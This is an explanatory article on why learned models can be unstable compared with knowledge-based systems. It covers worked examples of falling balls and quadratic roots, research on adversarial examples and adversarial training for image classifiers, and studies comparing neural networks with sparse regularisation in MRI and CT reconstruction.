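# Instability in learned models compared with knowledge-based systems

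## Systems built from knowledge and systems built from data

Engineers have two main ways to make a computer answer questions about the world. They can write down what they know about the problem and have the computer derive answers from it, or they can collect questions with their correct answers and have a training procedure find a function that reproduces those answers. The second approach now dominates artificial intelligence. People have long worried that small, irrelevant changes to the input can make a trained system's output badly wrong. A common explanation is that the system contains no account of the problem it solves.

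Such an account is a *problem model*, an explicit statement of how the quantities in a problem depend on one another, in the form of rules, equations or a description of a sensor. A *knowledge-based system* derives its behaviour from a problem model that people wrote down. The classic kind is the expert system, which combines a knowledge base of facts and rules with an inference engine that applies them. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), written to interpret the EU's AI Act, give early programs for medical diagnosis as an example. The builders of these programs encoded what a range of doctors knew, and the programs drew conclusions from a patient's symptoms. For example, a knowledge base might hold the rules "fever and a stiff neck suggest meningitis" and "suspected meningitis calls for a lumbar puncture". When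 a user enters the two symptoms, the engine matches them to the first rule and adds suspected meningitis to its list of facts, which triggers the second rule. In its broad sense, "knowledge-based system" also covers physics-based simulation, such as a weather model that steps the equations of air motion forward in time.

A *learned model* is a function whose parameters (adjustable numbers) are fitted to examples by a training procedure. The Commission's example is a spam filter. People label a collection of e-mails "spam" or "not spam", and the system learns patterns from them that it applies to new mail. If the filter is a neural network, it turns each message into numbers, passes them through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear steps, and produces a score. Training compares the score with the human label, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many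 times. Nobody writes down what makes a message spam. Something like a problem model may form inside the network, but the training procedure doesn't require one.

Most real systems combine learned and knowledge-based components. *Robustness and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence* (Hamon, Junklewitz and Sanchez, 2020) describes the usual arrangement, in which a learned model sits inside a more traditional program, often with other hand-written code around it. The Commission's guidelines describe the reverse, a physics-based forecast in which machine learning replaces computationally demanding parts of the calculation, such as cloud microphysics or turbulence. Comparing the two approaches therefore often means comparing components, and when a product fails, the learned part may not be the cause.

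### A falling ball

The time a ball takes to fall from height h is t = √(2h/g), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. This is a very small knowledge-based system whose problem model is one equation.

Someone who does not have the equation but has timed two drops, 0.45 s from 1 m and 1.43 s from 10 m, could most simply draw a straight line through both points, t = 0.343 + 0.108h. This is a learned model with two parameters and a perfect fit to its training data. Between 1 m and 10 m its error never exceeds 0.13 s, which would be fine for many purposes. At 100 m, however, it predicts 11.2 s, while the formula gives 4.5 s, and at 0 m it predicts a third of a second instead of zero. These errors result from *distribution shift*, a difference between the data used to fit a model and the data it is later applied to.

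The formula can fail too, because it leaves out air resistance. For a feather dropped from 10 m, it still gives 1.43 s, since neither the weight nor the shape of the object appears in it. *Discovery of Physics from Data* (de Silva, Higdon and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard correction, a drag force F = ½ρv²AC, where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, A the cross-section of the object and C a drag coefficient. But C changes with speed and with the roughness of the surface, so a problem model that treats it as a constant is better than the bare formula but still incomplete.

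De Silva and colleagues used data from real drops, in which experimenters had filmed a set of sports balls falling, twice each, from a bridge in Vancouver about 35 m above the landing site. The free-fall formula without air resistance gives 2.7 s for every ball. In the films, the perforated plastic balls landed later than the others, though all the balls landed within a second of each other. De Silva and colleagues argue that an algorithm that simply regresses on such measurements would arrive at Aristotle's theory, in which the speed of a fall depends on the object's weight, and would miss the underlying constant acceleration. None of the balls appeared to have reached terminal velocity before landing, and they warn that a model inferred from that one regime may not carry over to others.

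Data can also repair a problem model. *Symbolic Physics Learner* (2022) used records of the same kind of ball drop and searched automatically for a formula for each ball. It compared the results with three formulas that physicists had derived by hand to account for air resistance. The learned formulas gave the best predictions for 9 of the 11 balls. The fitting and test data came from the same experiments, so the result doesn't show how well the formulas would predict at 100 m.

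### Instability and ill-conditioning

Neither the line at 100 m nor the formula with the feather is an example of instability. A second learned model, fitted to the same two drops, provides one. It predicts 0.45 s for any height below 5.5 m and 1.43 s for any height above it, as a decision tree with a single split would. Like the line, it fits its training data perfectly.

| | 5.499 m | 5.501 m | 100 m |
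| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formula | 1.06 s | 1.06 s | 4.5 s |
| Straight line | 0.94 s | 0.94 s | 11.2 s |
| Two-value rule | 0.45 s | 1.43 s | 1.43 s |

Two millimetres of extra height add almost a full second to the two-value rule's answer, well inside the range of the training data. *Instability* means that a small change in the input causes a large change in the output that the problem itself does not require. The usual measure is the *Lipschitz constant*, the largest value of |f(x) − f(x′)| / |x − x′| over all pairs of distinct inputs x and x′ in some region. It is 0.108 seconds per metre for the line everywhere and 0.226 for the formula from 1 m upwards, so the line is more stable by this measure. For the two-value rule the ratio has no upper limit, because two heights on opposite sides of the split can be arbitrarily close together. Yet the two-value rule is closer to the truth at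 100 m than the line is. Stability and accuracy under distribution shift are therefore separate properties.

When the input is an image, x is a list of many thousands of pixel values and |x − x′| is a distance between two such lists. An attacker can make a small change in a great many directions and can search for the worst one. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gives a wrong output. Hamon and colleagues show a photograph of a school bus that a network classifies correctly. When an almost invisible pattern is added to the pixels, the network assigns a wrong label with high confidence.

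The clause "although the problem itself does not require it" matters in the definition because some problems are themselves sensitive to small changes in input. The formula is also steep near the ground. Raising the ball from 0 to 1 mm adds 14 milliseconds to the fall, a rate of 14 seconds per metre, and the rate grows without limit for smaller heights. This steepness is a property of falling itself, so every accurate method must show it. Sensitivity that belongs to the problem in this way is called *ill-conditioning*. *On the Condition of Numerical Problems* illustrates this with a hypothetical algorithm of infinite precision. The algorithm adds no error of its own, but an error in the input can still be magnified in the output.

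Numerical analysts measure this with a condition number, the ratio of the percentage change in the output to the percentage change in the input. For a function of one variable, Higham (2020), in *What Is a Condition Number?*, gives it as |x f′(x)/f(x)|. For the fall time this is ½ at every height, so a 1% error in the height causes a 0.5% error in the time. The problem is therefore well-conditioned in percentages, although the sensitivity in seconds per metre grows without limit as the height approaches zero. Higham notes that the condition number depends on whether changes are measured in percentages or absolute units, and so does any claim that a system is "too sensitive".

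Reversing the problem changes its condition number. Someone who drops a stone down a well can work out the depth from the time until the splash. The fall-time formula is then a *forward model*, a known rule for computing which measurements a given object would produce, and the task is to run it backwards to get h = ½gt² (ignoring the time the sound takes). The condition number is now 2, so a 1% error in timing becomes a 2% error in depth. No method can reduce that error without more information. Medical scanners pose the same kind of backward problem, often with far worse conditioning.

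A calculation can be unstable even when its model of the problem is complete and correct. Gleich (2016), in *Conditioning and Stability*, lists two common ways for a numerical computation to go wrong, a problem that is sensitive to small changes and an algorithm that introduces large errors. The school formula for quadratic equations can introduce large errors even when the problem is not sensitive. For x² − 1000x + 1 = 0, working to six significant digits, the formula correctly gives 0.001 for the smaller root. If the 1000 becomes 1001, the true root moves by only a tenth of a percent, but the formula gives 0 because it subtracts two numbers that have become equal after rounding. Computing the larger root first and dividing 1 by it is mathematically equivalent and avoids this error.

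For the ball and the quadratic, one can compute how sensitive the problem is and compare that with the system's sensitivity. Nobody has an equation that allows this for images. A classifier's label has to change somewhere between a picture of a bus and a picture of a lorry, and a jump near that border is legitimate. Researchers rely on human judgement instead. If a person sees no difference between two pictures, the classifier should give them the same label. This standard is reasonable, but it makes the definition of instability in image classifiers depend partly on human vision.

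### Robustness of what, to what

Much of the literature uses "robust" for the absence of any of these failures, so they get confused with one another. *Reliability in Machine Learning*, by Grote, Genin and Sullivan, summarises a remedy that Freiesleben and Grote proposed in 2023. On their analysis, a claim of robustness must state what should stay stable (the target), what changes (the modifier), how far the modifier may change, and how much loss of performance is tolerable. The permitted change depends on what is reasonable to expect in the setting, and the tolerable loss depends on how serious errors would be.

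The ball example shows why we need to name the modifier before asking whether the straight line or the formula is more robust. If an error of 0.13 s is tolerable, the straight line's accuracy is robust to changes of height between 1 m and 10 m, but not to changes up to 100 m. For a dense ball, the formula's accuracy is robust to both, but it is not robust to replacing the ball with a feather. In these terms, instability concerns a small change to a single input, while distribution shift is a change in the whole population of inputs. A wrong problem model may not show up as a lack of robustness at all, because its predictions can be stable but consistently wrong, as the formula's are for the feather.

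The training data can be a modifier too. Grote and colleagues contrast a straight line, which hardly moves when one data point moves, with a polynomial of degree five, which may change a great deal. Suppose we time the ball's fall from 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 m, and the stopwatch is off by a hundredth of a second at 8 m. The best-fitting straight line's prediction for 24 m then moves by 0.004 s, while the prediction of the degree-five polynomial through the same six points moves by 35 s. This sensitivity to the training examples is different from the finished model's sensitivity to its input.

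A *guarantee* is a proved statement that a property holds whenever stated assumptions hold, and it too must be qualified. Standard statistics provides one for learned models. If 1,000 test examples are drawn at random from the same population as future inputs, and played no part in choosing the model, the chance that the measured success rate is off by more than five percentage points is below 1.4%. As Grote and colleagues stress, the theory guarantees nothing once the population changes. It also does not cover instability, because it concerns average performance on randomly drawn inputs, and adversarial examples are chosen deliberately.

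### Three claims

The usual criticism of learned models is that they are unstable because they do not understand the problem. This criticism combines claims that need different evidence.

1. Learned models are unstable.
2. They are unstable because they lack a problem model.
3. Knowledge-based systems avoid this instability.

Hamon and colleagues presented the first two to policymakers in a report for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, whose reports do not commit the Commission to a policy. In their summary, they warn of "various and serious vulnerabilities" that could lead systems into uncontrolled behaviour or let an adversary deceive them. They attribute the weakness to how the systems are built. A learned model picks up complex structure from data, but the patterns it learns are limited "by the lack of explicit rules or logical mechanisms", and there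 is no strong guarantee that the correlations it extracts correspond to causes. The vulnerabilities they mean go beyond instability and include, for instance, the planting of false training data. They do not test their explanation in the summary.

The second claim, that learned models are unstable because they lack a problem model, is not true in general, since the straight line has no problem model and is very stable. People who make the claim mean networks with millions of parameters and inputs with thousands of dimensions. Whether it holds for those networks is an empirical question, because the instability might instead come from the number of dimensions, too few examples, or the training procedure. If the missing problem model is the cause, adding one should make a network more stable when nothing else changes.

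Testing the third claim requires comparing both kinds of system on the same problem under the same disturbance. The quadratic formula shows that a correct problem model is not enough to ensure stability. Expert systems also have a reputation for brittleness, meaning abrupt failure just outside the cases their developers had in mind. Many of their rules contain thresholds. A rule that begins "if the temperature is above 38 degrees" has the same form as the two-value rule for the ball, and it can produce different conclusions for patients at 37.9 and 38.1 degrees.

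## Experiments on image classifiers

Most of the evidence that learned models are unstable comes from image classifiers. They are convenient to study because an experimenter can compute how each pixel affects the output and check by eye whether an altered picture still shows the same thing. Much of the work uses CIFAR-10, a public collection of colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, deer and ships. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels, each with three colour values, so the classifier receives 3,072 numbers, scaled here from 0 to 1.

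### Finding an adversarial example

The search for adversarial examples uses the same kind of calculation as training. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the *loss*, a number that is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability and large when it doesn't. To do this, the training procedure computes the gradient of the loss, meaning how fast the loss would change with each weight. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, and shifts the pixels in the direction that raises the loss.

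The usual method is *projected gradient descent*, or PGD. The attacker chooses a bound on the change to each colour value, often 8/255, which is eight steps on the brightness scale of an ordinary image file. The attacker then repeats three operations:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current picture.
2. Move every colour value by 2/255, up or down, whichever raises the loss.
3. Pull back any value that is now more than 8/255 from the original or outside the range 0 to 1.

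In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) ran ten rounds with these settings against a ResNet18, a common mid-sized network. The attack was the targeted variant, in which the attacker picks a wrong label in advance and lowers the loss for that label. It succeeded in 99.6% of attempts.

Researchers call the set of permitted changes the *threat model*. An ℓ∞ bound limits the change to each value separately. The main alternative, an ℓ2 bound, limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A common ℓ2 bound on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which comes to just over two brightness steps per value if the attacker spreads the change evenly.

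### The first demonstration

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed the effect in deep networks and coined the term "adversarial examples". They chose a wrong label l and looked for the smallest change r that would produce it, by minimising c|r| + loss(x + r, l) while keeping all pixels in their legal range. They adjusted c, the weight given to the size of the change, until the network's output was l. The search succeeded for every picture they tried, on several kinds of network. In one set of examples, a leading classifier of the time labelled all the altered photographs "ostrich".

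They also compared these changes with random noise on handwritten digits. One small network misread only 1.64% of clean test digits. Adversarial changes with a root-mean-square size of 0.058 per pixel reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero, whereas random noise five times as large caused errors on only 5% of them. The network was therefore stable against almost every small change except those in particular directions, which an attacker has to search for. Testing with random noise can miss this instability completely.

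Szegedy and colleagues also attacked linear classifiers, which only add up weighted pixel values, and found that they were unstable too, so depth was not the cause either. One failed at a distortion of 0.062. A version with much smaller weights did not fail until 0.14, but it misclassified 20% of the clean test digits.

Other networks, including ones trained on entirely separate data, also misclassified many of the altered images. On the digits, images that Szegedy and colleagues computed for one small network caused an error rate of 20.3% in another, although larger random noise caused no errors. So the weakness can't simply be an accident of one training run.

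*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) took these results as a sign that classifiers are "not learning the true underlying concepts that determine the correct output label", an early form of the claim that a missing problem model causes the instability. The paper also noted that people tended to blame deep networks in particular, even though linear classifiers have the same problem. It attributed the instability of deep networks to their behaving too much like linear ones.

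### Learning from wrongly labelled pictures

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that the sensitive directions contain real information about the label. They defined a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every picture.

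A made-up example shows how a feature can be useful without being robust. Suppose every picture of a cat contains a fixed speckle pattern that shifts each of the 3,072 values up or down by 0.01, and every picture of a dog contains the reverse pattern. People would not notice the speckle, but a program that averages over the whole pattern would tell cats from dogs almost perfectly, even under random pixel noise ten times as strong. An attacker could turn the cat pattern into the dog pattern by changing every value by 0.02, and people would still see a cat.

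To find out whether real photographs contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10 and used PGD, with an ℓ2 bound of 0.5, to push each training picture towards a target class. They then labelled each altered picture with its target class. To a person, these pictures look like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network only on these pictures and tested it on clean, correctly labelled ones.

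The researchers ran two versions of the experiment. In one, they chose the target class at random. In the other, they used the next class in the list, so every cat was labelled "deer" and every deer was labelled "dog". They repeated both versions on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, using a version that groups its categories into nine classes.

| Training data | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on clean nine-class ImageNet |
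| --- | --- | --- |
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, shifted targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the more surprising result, because a network that had learned from the visible content of those pictures would label a clean cat "deer" and get nearly everything wrong. This network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned something about real deer from alterations that people can't see.

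This poses a problem for the view that unstable networks have failed to learn their problem. The task was to predict labels, and the invisible patterns do predict labels. Nothing in the training data indicates that a classifier should ignore them because people do. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that robust classifiers will need human preferences built explicitly into training, which would amount to adding part of a problem model. That part would describe how people see as much as what makes an animal a deer.

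### Replies and rival explanations

The random-target result is weaker evidence than the shifted-target result, even though its accuracy is higher (63.3% against 43.7%). Pushing a picture towards "aeroplane" may make it slightly bluer, and people use that cue too. Even a faint cue helps when the labels are otherwise random. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a linear classifier that could use only ten robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy when trained on the random-target data, but only 6.81%, which is below chance, when trained on the shifted-target data.

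Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. Nakkiran searched for changes that fool one network while ten others, trained separately for the same task, still give the right label. These changes transferred to a fresh network 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD attacks. When Nakkiran repeated the shifted-target experiment under an ℓ∞ bound, training on ordinary PGD examples gave 23.7% accuracy on clean pictures, while training on the non-transferring examples gave 2.5%.

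A second experiment by Nakkiran is more directly relevant to the missing problem model. The task is to tell all-black pictures from all-white ones, with a little pixel noise and wrong labels on 10% of the training examples. Pixel values run from about −1 to 1, and a simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 until it reproduced 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones. After that, a change of 0.01 flipped its answer on almost every test picture. The same network was robust after one pass through the data. It had no written description of black and white at either point, so the instability came from fitting the wrong labels.

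In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept that such "bugs" exist and say they never meant to claim that useful features explain every adversarial example. They argue that removing the bugs would not be enough.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose a different mechanism and say that the field still has no consensus. *Superposition* means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and activating one slightly activates others. These side effects stay small on normal inputs, but an attacker can combine many of them against one target. In toy models that represent 100 features with 20 units, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition made the models more vulnerable, and that training for robustness reduced superposition. In ResNet18 they could test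 only whether training for robustness reduced superposition, and only with an indirect measure, because nobody knows how to control superposition in a real network. If they are right, the underlying cause of the vulnerability is the overlap between features, which could occur whether or not those features describe the task well.

### Signal, noise or artefact

If invisible patterns help predict labels, scientists who use neural networks have to decide whether to trust those patterns. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that they could be artefacts, a third possibility besides signal and noise. An artefact comes from the interaction between the data and the way an instrument processes them, and it can still be useful for prediction. A lens flare, for example, shows where the light sources are, although the flare is not an object in the scene.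 Another of Buckner's examples is the Gibbs phenomenon, in which a sum of sine waves approximating a sudden step overshoots next to the jump. The overshoot shows where the jump is but makes the jump look larger than it is.

Buckner opposes discarding such patterns. A pattern can be real even if humans miss it. Some birds, for example, have an extra type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that looks plain to people. Buckner also speculates that networks that predict protein folding may owe their success to patterns of this kind, spread over the whole molecule, that human experts can't interpret. One proposed test is whether the same pattern turns up under very different learning methods. Another is to intervene on the pattern, since an artifact such as a lens flare can be edited out of a photograph without dimming the lamp that caused it.

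Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, ran something close to the first test. They made one set of pictures containing only the patterns an ordinary classifier responds to, and another containing only those a robust classifier responds to. They trained networks on each set with ordinary labelled learning and with three methods that use no labels. The scores below, for a collection of small photographs called Tiny-ImageNet, are each method's accuracy when trained on the extracted patterns divided by its accuracy when trained on the raw pictures.

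| Learning method | Robust patterns | Non-robust patterns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled examples | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Removing added noise (diffusion) | 0.861 | 0.141 |
| Matching two versions of a picture (contrastive) | 0.775 | 0.074 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the non-robust patterns are shortcuts specific to one way of learning. By Buckner's test, they therefore look like artefacts, at least in photographs. Both sets of patterns came from classifiers trained on labels, which arguably favours that method, but the robust patterns still carried over well to others.

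### Adversarial training

The main defence is to train on attacks. In *adversarial training*, the training procedure looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where L is the loss, x a training picture, y its correct label and δ the attacker's change. For each batch of pictures, the procedure first does the inner maximisation, using PGD to find a change that makes the current network's loss as large as possible. It then does one step of the outer minimisation, adjusting the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures with their correct labels. The next batch needs fresh attacks because the network has changed. Ilyas and colleagues used seven PGD steps per picture, which makes training roughly eight times as expensive. Their CIFAR-10 results, with ℓ2 bounds, were:

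| Training | Clean pictures | Attack, bound 0.25 | Attack, bound 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

This is a large gain in stability for a loss of 4.4 points of clean accuracy. If the network has to give up patterns that do predict the label, it should lose some accuracy. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) reports the same trade-off in networks of two sizes, where putting more weight on robustness raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy.

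Nobody gave the adversarially trained network rules about cats or ships, so a network can become much more stable without a full problem model. But the procedure relies on one piece of human knowledge, that changes within the bound don't alter what a picture shows. One could call this a fragment of a problem model, and its benefit may not extend far beyond the changes it covers. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites work in which shifting hue and saturation, with brightness unchanged, cut classifiers' accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 10%, no better than guessing.

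The reliability of a robust accuracy figure also depends on the attack used to measure it. PGD finds a bad change, but not necessarily the worst one, so the measured figure is an upper limit on the true one unless someone proves otherwise. *RobustBench*, the standard leaderboard, therefore runs every entry through AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that was a harder test than almost all the defences' own evaluations. It also invites outsiders to submit attacks tailored to a particular defence.

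On the leaderboard's best-known track, CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, a network from 2023 classified 93.27% of clean pictures correctly and 71.07% under attack. These figures come from a copy of the leaderboard in *Initial Query*, a page on security researcher Nicholas Carlini's website, and CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* lists the same result under that threat model. Although the network was trained with 50 million extra synthetic pictures, attacks could still change its answer from right to wrong on about 22 of every 100 pictures. This was a strong result for 2023 but may not be the record in 2026. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much clean accuracy models lose when they are made robust, still uses networks of about that age, with 98 robust models from this track dating from 2018 to 2024.

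Larger networks and training sets help, but they may not close the gap. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* describes earlier work on CIFAR-10 in which robustness rose with both, then levelled off near 90%. That is well above 71%, so classifiers can still improve. Part of the remaining shortfall comes from the test, because some of the altered pictures also fool people. A classifier that changes its answer on those pictures is not unstable in the sense that matters here.

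### People as the only comparison

No knowledge-based classifier of natural photographs is accurate enough for a useful comparison with the learned ones. Nobody has managed to define, in terms of pixel values, what makes a picture a picture of a cat, and a rule about pointed ears and whiskers would still require a way to find ears and whiskers. The experiments on image classifiers therefore show that these learned models are unstable, but not whether an equally accurate classifier with an explicit problem model would be more stable.

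People are the only other accurate classifiers of photographs, and they can be misled too. Buckner describes a 2018 experiment in which Elsayed and colleagues altered photographs in ways that could mislead people who saw them only briefly. In one example, viewers often mistook an altered photograph of a cat for a dog. Buckner also reports a 2019 study in which Zhou and Firestone showed people images that networks had classified confidently, many of them apparently meaningless. When asked which label a computer had probably chosen, people did better than chance on most of the images. Zhou and Firestone suggest that networks capture what things look like to people but cannot distinguish that from what the things are.

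People still cope far better with the small changes that defeat an ordinary network. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because an attacker can compute a network's gradient and follow it to an input the network misclassifies, which nobody can do with human vision. Human vision may seem more stable than it is because we have no equally good way to attack it.

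## Experiments on medical image reconstruction

Medical image reconstruction allows a comparison between learned and knowledge-based systems that is missing for photographs. Physicists know a scanner's forward model, so they can compute the measurements a given body would produce. Accurate reconstruction methods based on this model existed before neural networks were used for the task. An experimenter can give both kinds of system the same disturbed measurements and compare the errors in the resulting images.

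A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner doesn't record pixels. Each measurement describes one wave pattern, coarse or fine, that runs across the whole image, and the Fourier transform is the formula that relates pixels to these waves. In computed tomography (CT), each measurement gives the total absorption of X-rays along one line through the body, and the Radon transform relates pixels to these totals. Both formulas are linear, so one equation covers them:

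y = Ax + e,

where x is the image, A the forward model, y the measurements and e the noise.

To shorten an MRI scan or reduce the X-ray dose, operators record fewer measurements than the image has pixels. One experiment described below uses 10,941 frequencies for an image of 65,536 pixels. Infinitely many images then fit the measurements, so to choose one, a reconstruction method needs some assumption about what bodies look like. The complete problem model therefore combines a forward model, which comes from physics, with a description of plausible images, which people can write down or a network can learn from earlier scans.

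### Sparse regularisation

The usual hand-written description is that images are *sparse*, meaning that in a suitable representation most of the numbers are zero or nearly zero. One representation lists the differences between neighbouring pixels, which are zero wherever the brightness is even. The sum of the sizes of these differences is the image's *total variation*. Another representation uses wavelets, small wave patterns of different sizes and positions, most of which contribute almost nothing to a typical image.

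Suppose a scanner measures only two sums from a row of four pixels. The first two pixels add up to 0 and the last two add up to 10. The rows (0, 0, 5, 5) and (0, 0, 10, 0) both fit, as do infinitely many others. The first row has a total variation of 5, the lowest of any row that fits, and the second has 20. A method that minimises total variation therefore picks (0, 0, 5, 5). If a measurement error changes the first sum from 0 to 0.1, the answer barely changes, to (0.05, 0.05, 5, 5). The method is stable here, but its answer would be wrong if the body contained one bright spot, (0, 0, 10, 0), because it would spread the spot over two pixels.

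With noisy measurements an exact fit is undesirable, so the method looks for the image that minimises

‖Ax − y‖² + λ · TV(x).

The first term penalises disagreement with the measurements, the second penalises total variation, and λ, which someone has to choose, sets the balance between them. This method is called *sparse regularisation*. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, guarantees that under suitable assumptions about A and x, noise of size at most η causes an image error of at most Cη, where C is a constant that limits how much the method can magnify the noise.

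### Three tests of six networks

In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, Antun, Renna and colleagues (2020) tested six published networks, using sparse regularisation as the control. If a disturbance spoiled a network's image but not the control's, they could attribute the failure to the network rather than to ill-conditioning.

Their test of tiny perturbations resembles the attacks on classifiers. A program searches for a small change r to the image that makes ‖f(y + Ar) − f(y)‖ large, where f is the network. For the test of small details, they drew card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT" into the image, as stand-ins for details such as a small tumour, and checked whether these were visible after reconstruction. Finally, they gave the networks more measurements than in training. Extra measurements normally improve images reconstructed by sparse regularisation.

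| Network | Scan and training images | Tiny perturbations | Inserted details | More measurements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep MRI | MRI, hearts | Severe artefacts | Preserved | Better image |
| AUTOMAP | MRI, brains | Severe artefacts | Preserved | Cannot accept them |
| MRI-VN | MRI, knees | Severe artefacts | Partly lost | No improvement |
| Med 50 | CT, medical images | Moderately unstable | – | Worse image |
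| DAGAN | MRI, brains | – | Badly blurred | Worse image |
| Ell 50 | CT, ellipses only | – | All lost | Steepest decline |

(A dash means that the main article describes no result.)

The Deep MRI network performed unevenly. It reproduced symbols and letters that were absent from its training data, and its reconstructions improved with more measurements. Yet a perturbation too small to see produced a false structure that a doctor would find hard to dismiss as an artefact. The same structure appeared when Antun and colleagues then added random noise a quarter as large as the perturbation, so the failure did not depend on one exact input.

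AUTOMAP failed in a different way. As the perturbation grew, a heart symbol in the brain image faded and then disappeared, while the rest of the image just looked noisy. Noise is common in MRI, so a reader might not realise that a detail was missing.

The test with inserted details measures something close to the opposite of instability, because a network that erases a visible symbol responds too little to a real change in the body. Ell 50 was trained only on ellipses, so its failure with letters is also an effect of distribution shift. Antun and colleagues found that networks that were very stable in one of these two tests tended to be very unstable in the other.

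MRI-VN is the most relevant network for the claim that lacking a model of the problem causes instability, because it has the forward model, A, built in. It alternates between a learned correction and a step that uses A to bring the image closer to the measurements. Deep MRI works similarly. Both networks still relied on a learned description of plausible images, and both produced severe artefacts under tiny perturbations, so including the physics of the scanner was not enough to make them stable.

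In every comparison Antun and colleagues show, the perturbation did not affect the sparse reconstruction. They concluded that deep learning "typically yields unstable methods" for image reconstruction.

### Attacking the control as well

Antun and colleagues had searched only for perturbations that harm networks. A perturbation fitted to one method is unlikely to be the worst one for another, so sparse regularisation, the control, had an easier test. Two groups later found ways to attack sparse regularisation directly, which is awkward because its output is the result of a minimisation and has no simple gradient.

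Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021), in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, compared four methods on ten MRI images of knees, using about a quarter of the usual measurements. Two were trained networks, U-net and VarNet. U-net cleans up a rough first reconstruction. VarNet, then the leading network on that data, also has the forward model built in. The third method, ConvDecoder, uses no training data and instead fits a network's weights from scratch to each scan. The fourth was sparse regularisation with wavelets. Darestani and colleagues searched for a separate perturbation against each method, limited to 8% of the measurements' size, and then tested all four methods on every perturbation.

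Each method was vulnerable to the perturbations made for it. Those made for U-net did relatively little harm to sparse regularisation, which agrees with Antun and colleagues' findings. But perturbations that badly damaged the sparse reconstruction had only a mild effect on U-net, so the damage was not inherent in the reconstruction problem. The knowledge-based method was therefore unstable too. Darestani and colleagues decline to rank the four methods, because a search may find the worst perturbation for one method and miss it for another.

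In *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020) trained more than 25 networks and compared them with total-variation minimisation. To attack total variation, they treated the repeated steps of the minimisation as layers of a network and computed the gradient through them. The table gives average errors for simulated MRI scans of overlapping ellipses. Errors are percentages of the size of the true image, and noise levels are percentages of the size of the measurements.

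| Method | No noise | 1% worst-case | 8% worst-case | 8% random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total variation | 0.44 | 4.34 | 20.72 | 5.52 |
| U-Net | 2.94 | 5.70 | 20.41 | 3.72 |
| Tiramisu, fixed inversion | 1.74 | 4.85 | 20.39 | 2.70 |
| Tiramisu, learned inversion | 1.75 | 4.94 | 20.55 | 2.70 |
| ItNet | 1.45 | 4.21 | 18.98 | 2.50 |

Total variation is well suited to ellipses of nearly even brightness, and it was by far the most accurate method without noise. It lost this advantage under worst-case noise, and all the networks did better than it under strong random noise. An error of 20.72% from 8% noise is compatible with the guarantee, since C can be larger than one. The average error of total variation stayed within about five times the noise at every noise level.

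The networks had a clearer advantage on real scans. On knee images, worst-case noise of 2.5% raised the average error of total variation from 8.4% to 13.0%, but raised that of U-Net only from 8.2% to 9.8%. Because knees are not made of patches of even brightness, total variation made them look like oil paintings, and this effect got worse as the noise increased.

Comparing the two Tiramisu rows tests the importance of the forward model more directly than anything in Antun and colleagues' work. The two networks share their main architecture, but one starts from the standard formula for turning frequencies into pixels, while the other learns this step from examples. The structure of the learned step is still partly based on the Fourier transform. Their errors are almost identical at every noise level. ItNet, which uses the measurements repeatedly, as MRI-VN and Deep MRI do, did somewhat better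 than a plain U-Net. On this evidence, a built-in forward model helps a little, and networks can match the robustness of total variation without a fixed one.

### Reasons for the disagreement

The two studies conflict partly because they asked different questions. Antun and colleagues asked whether a perturbation that ruins a network's image also ruins the sparse reconstruction, while Darestani and colleagues asked whether the sparse method has harmful perturbations of its own. The perturbations that harm the network may leave the sparse reconstruction intact even if each method is vulnerable to perturbations of its own.

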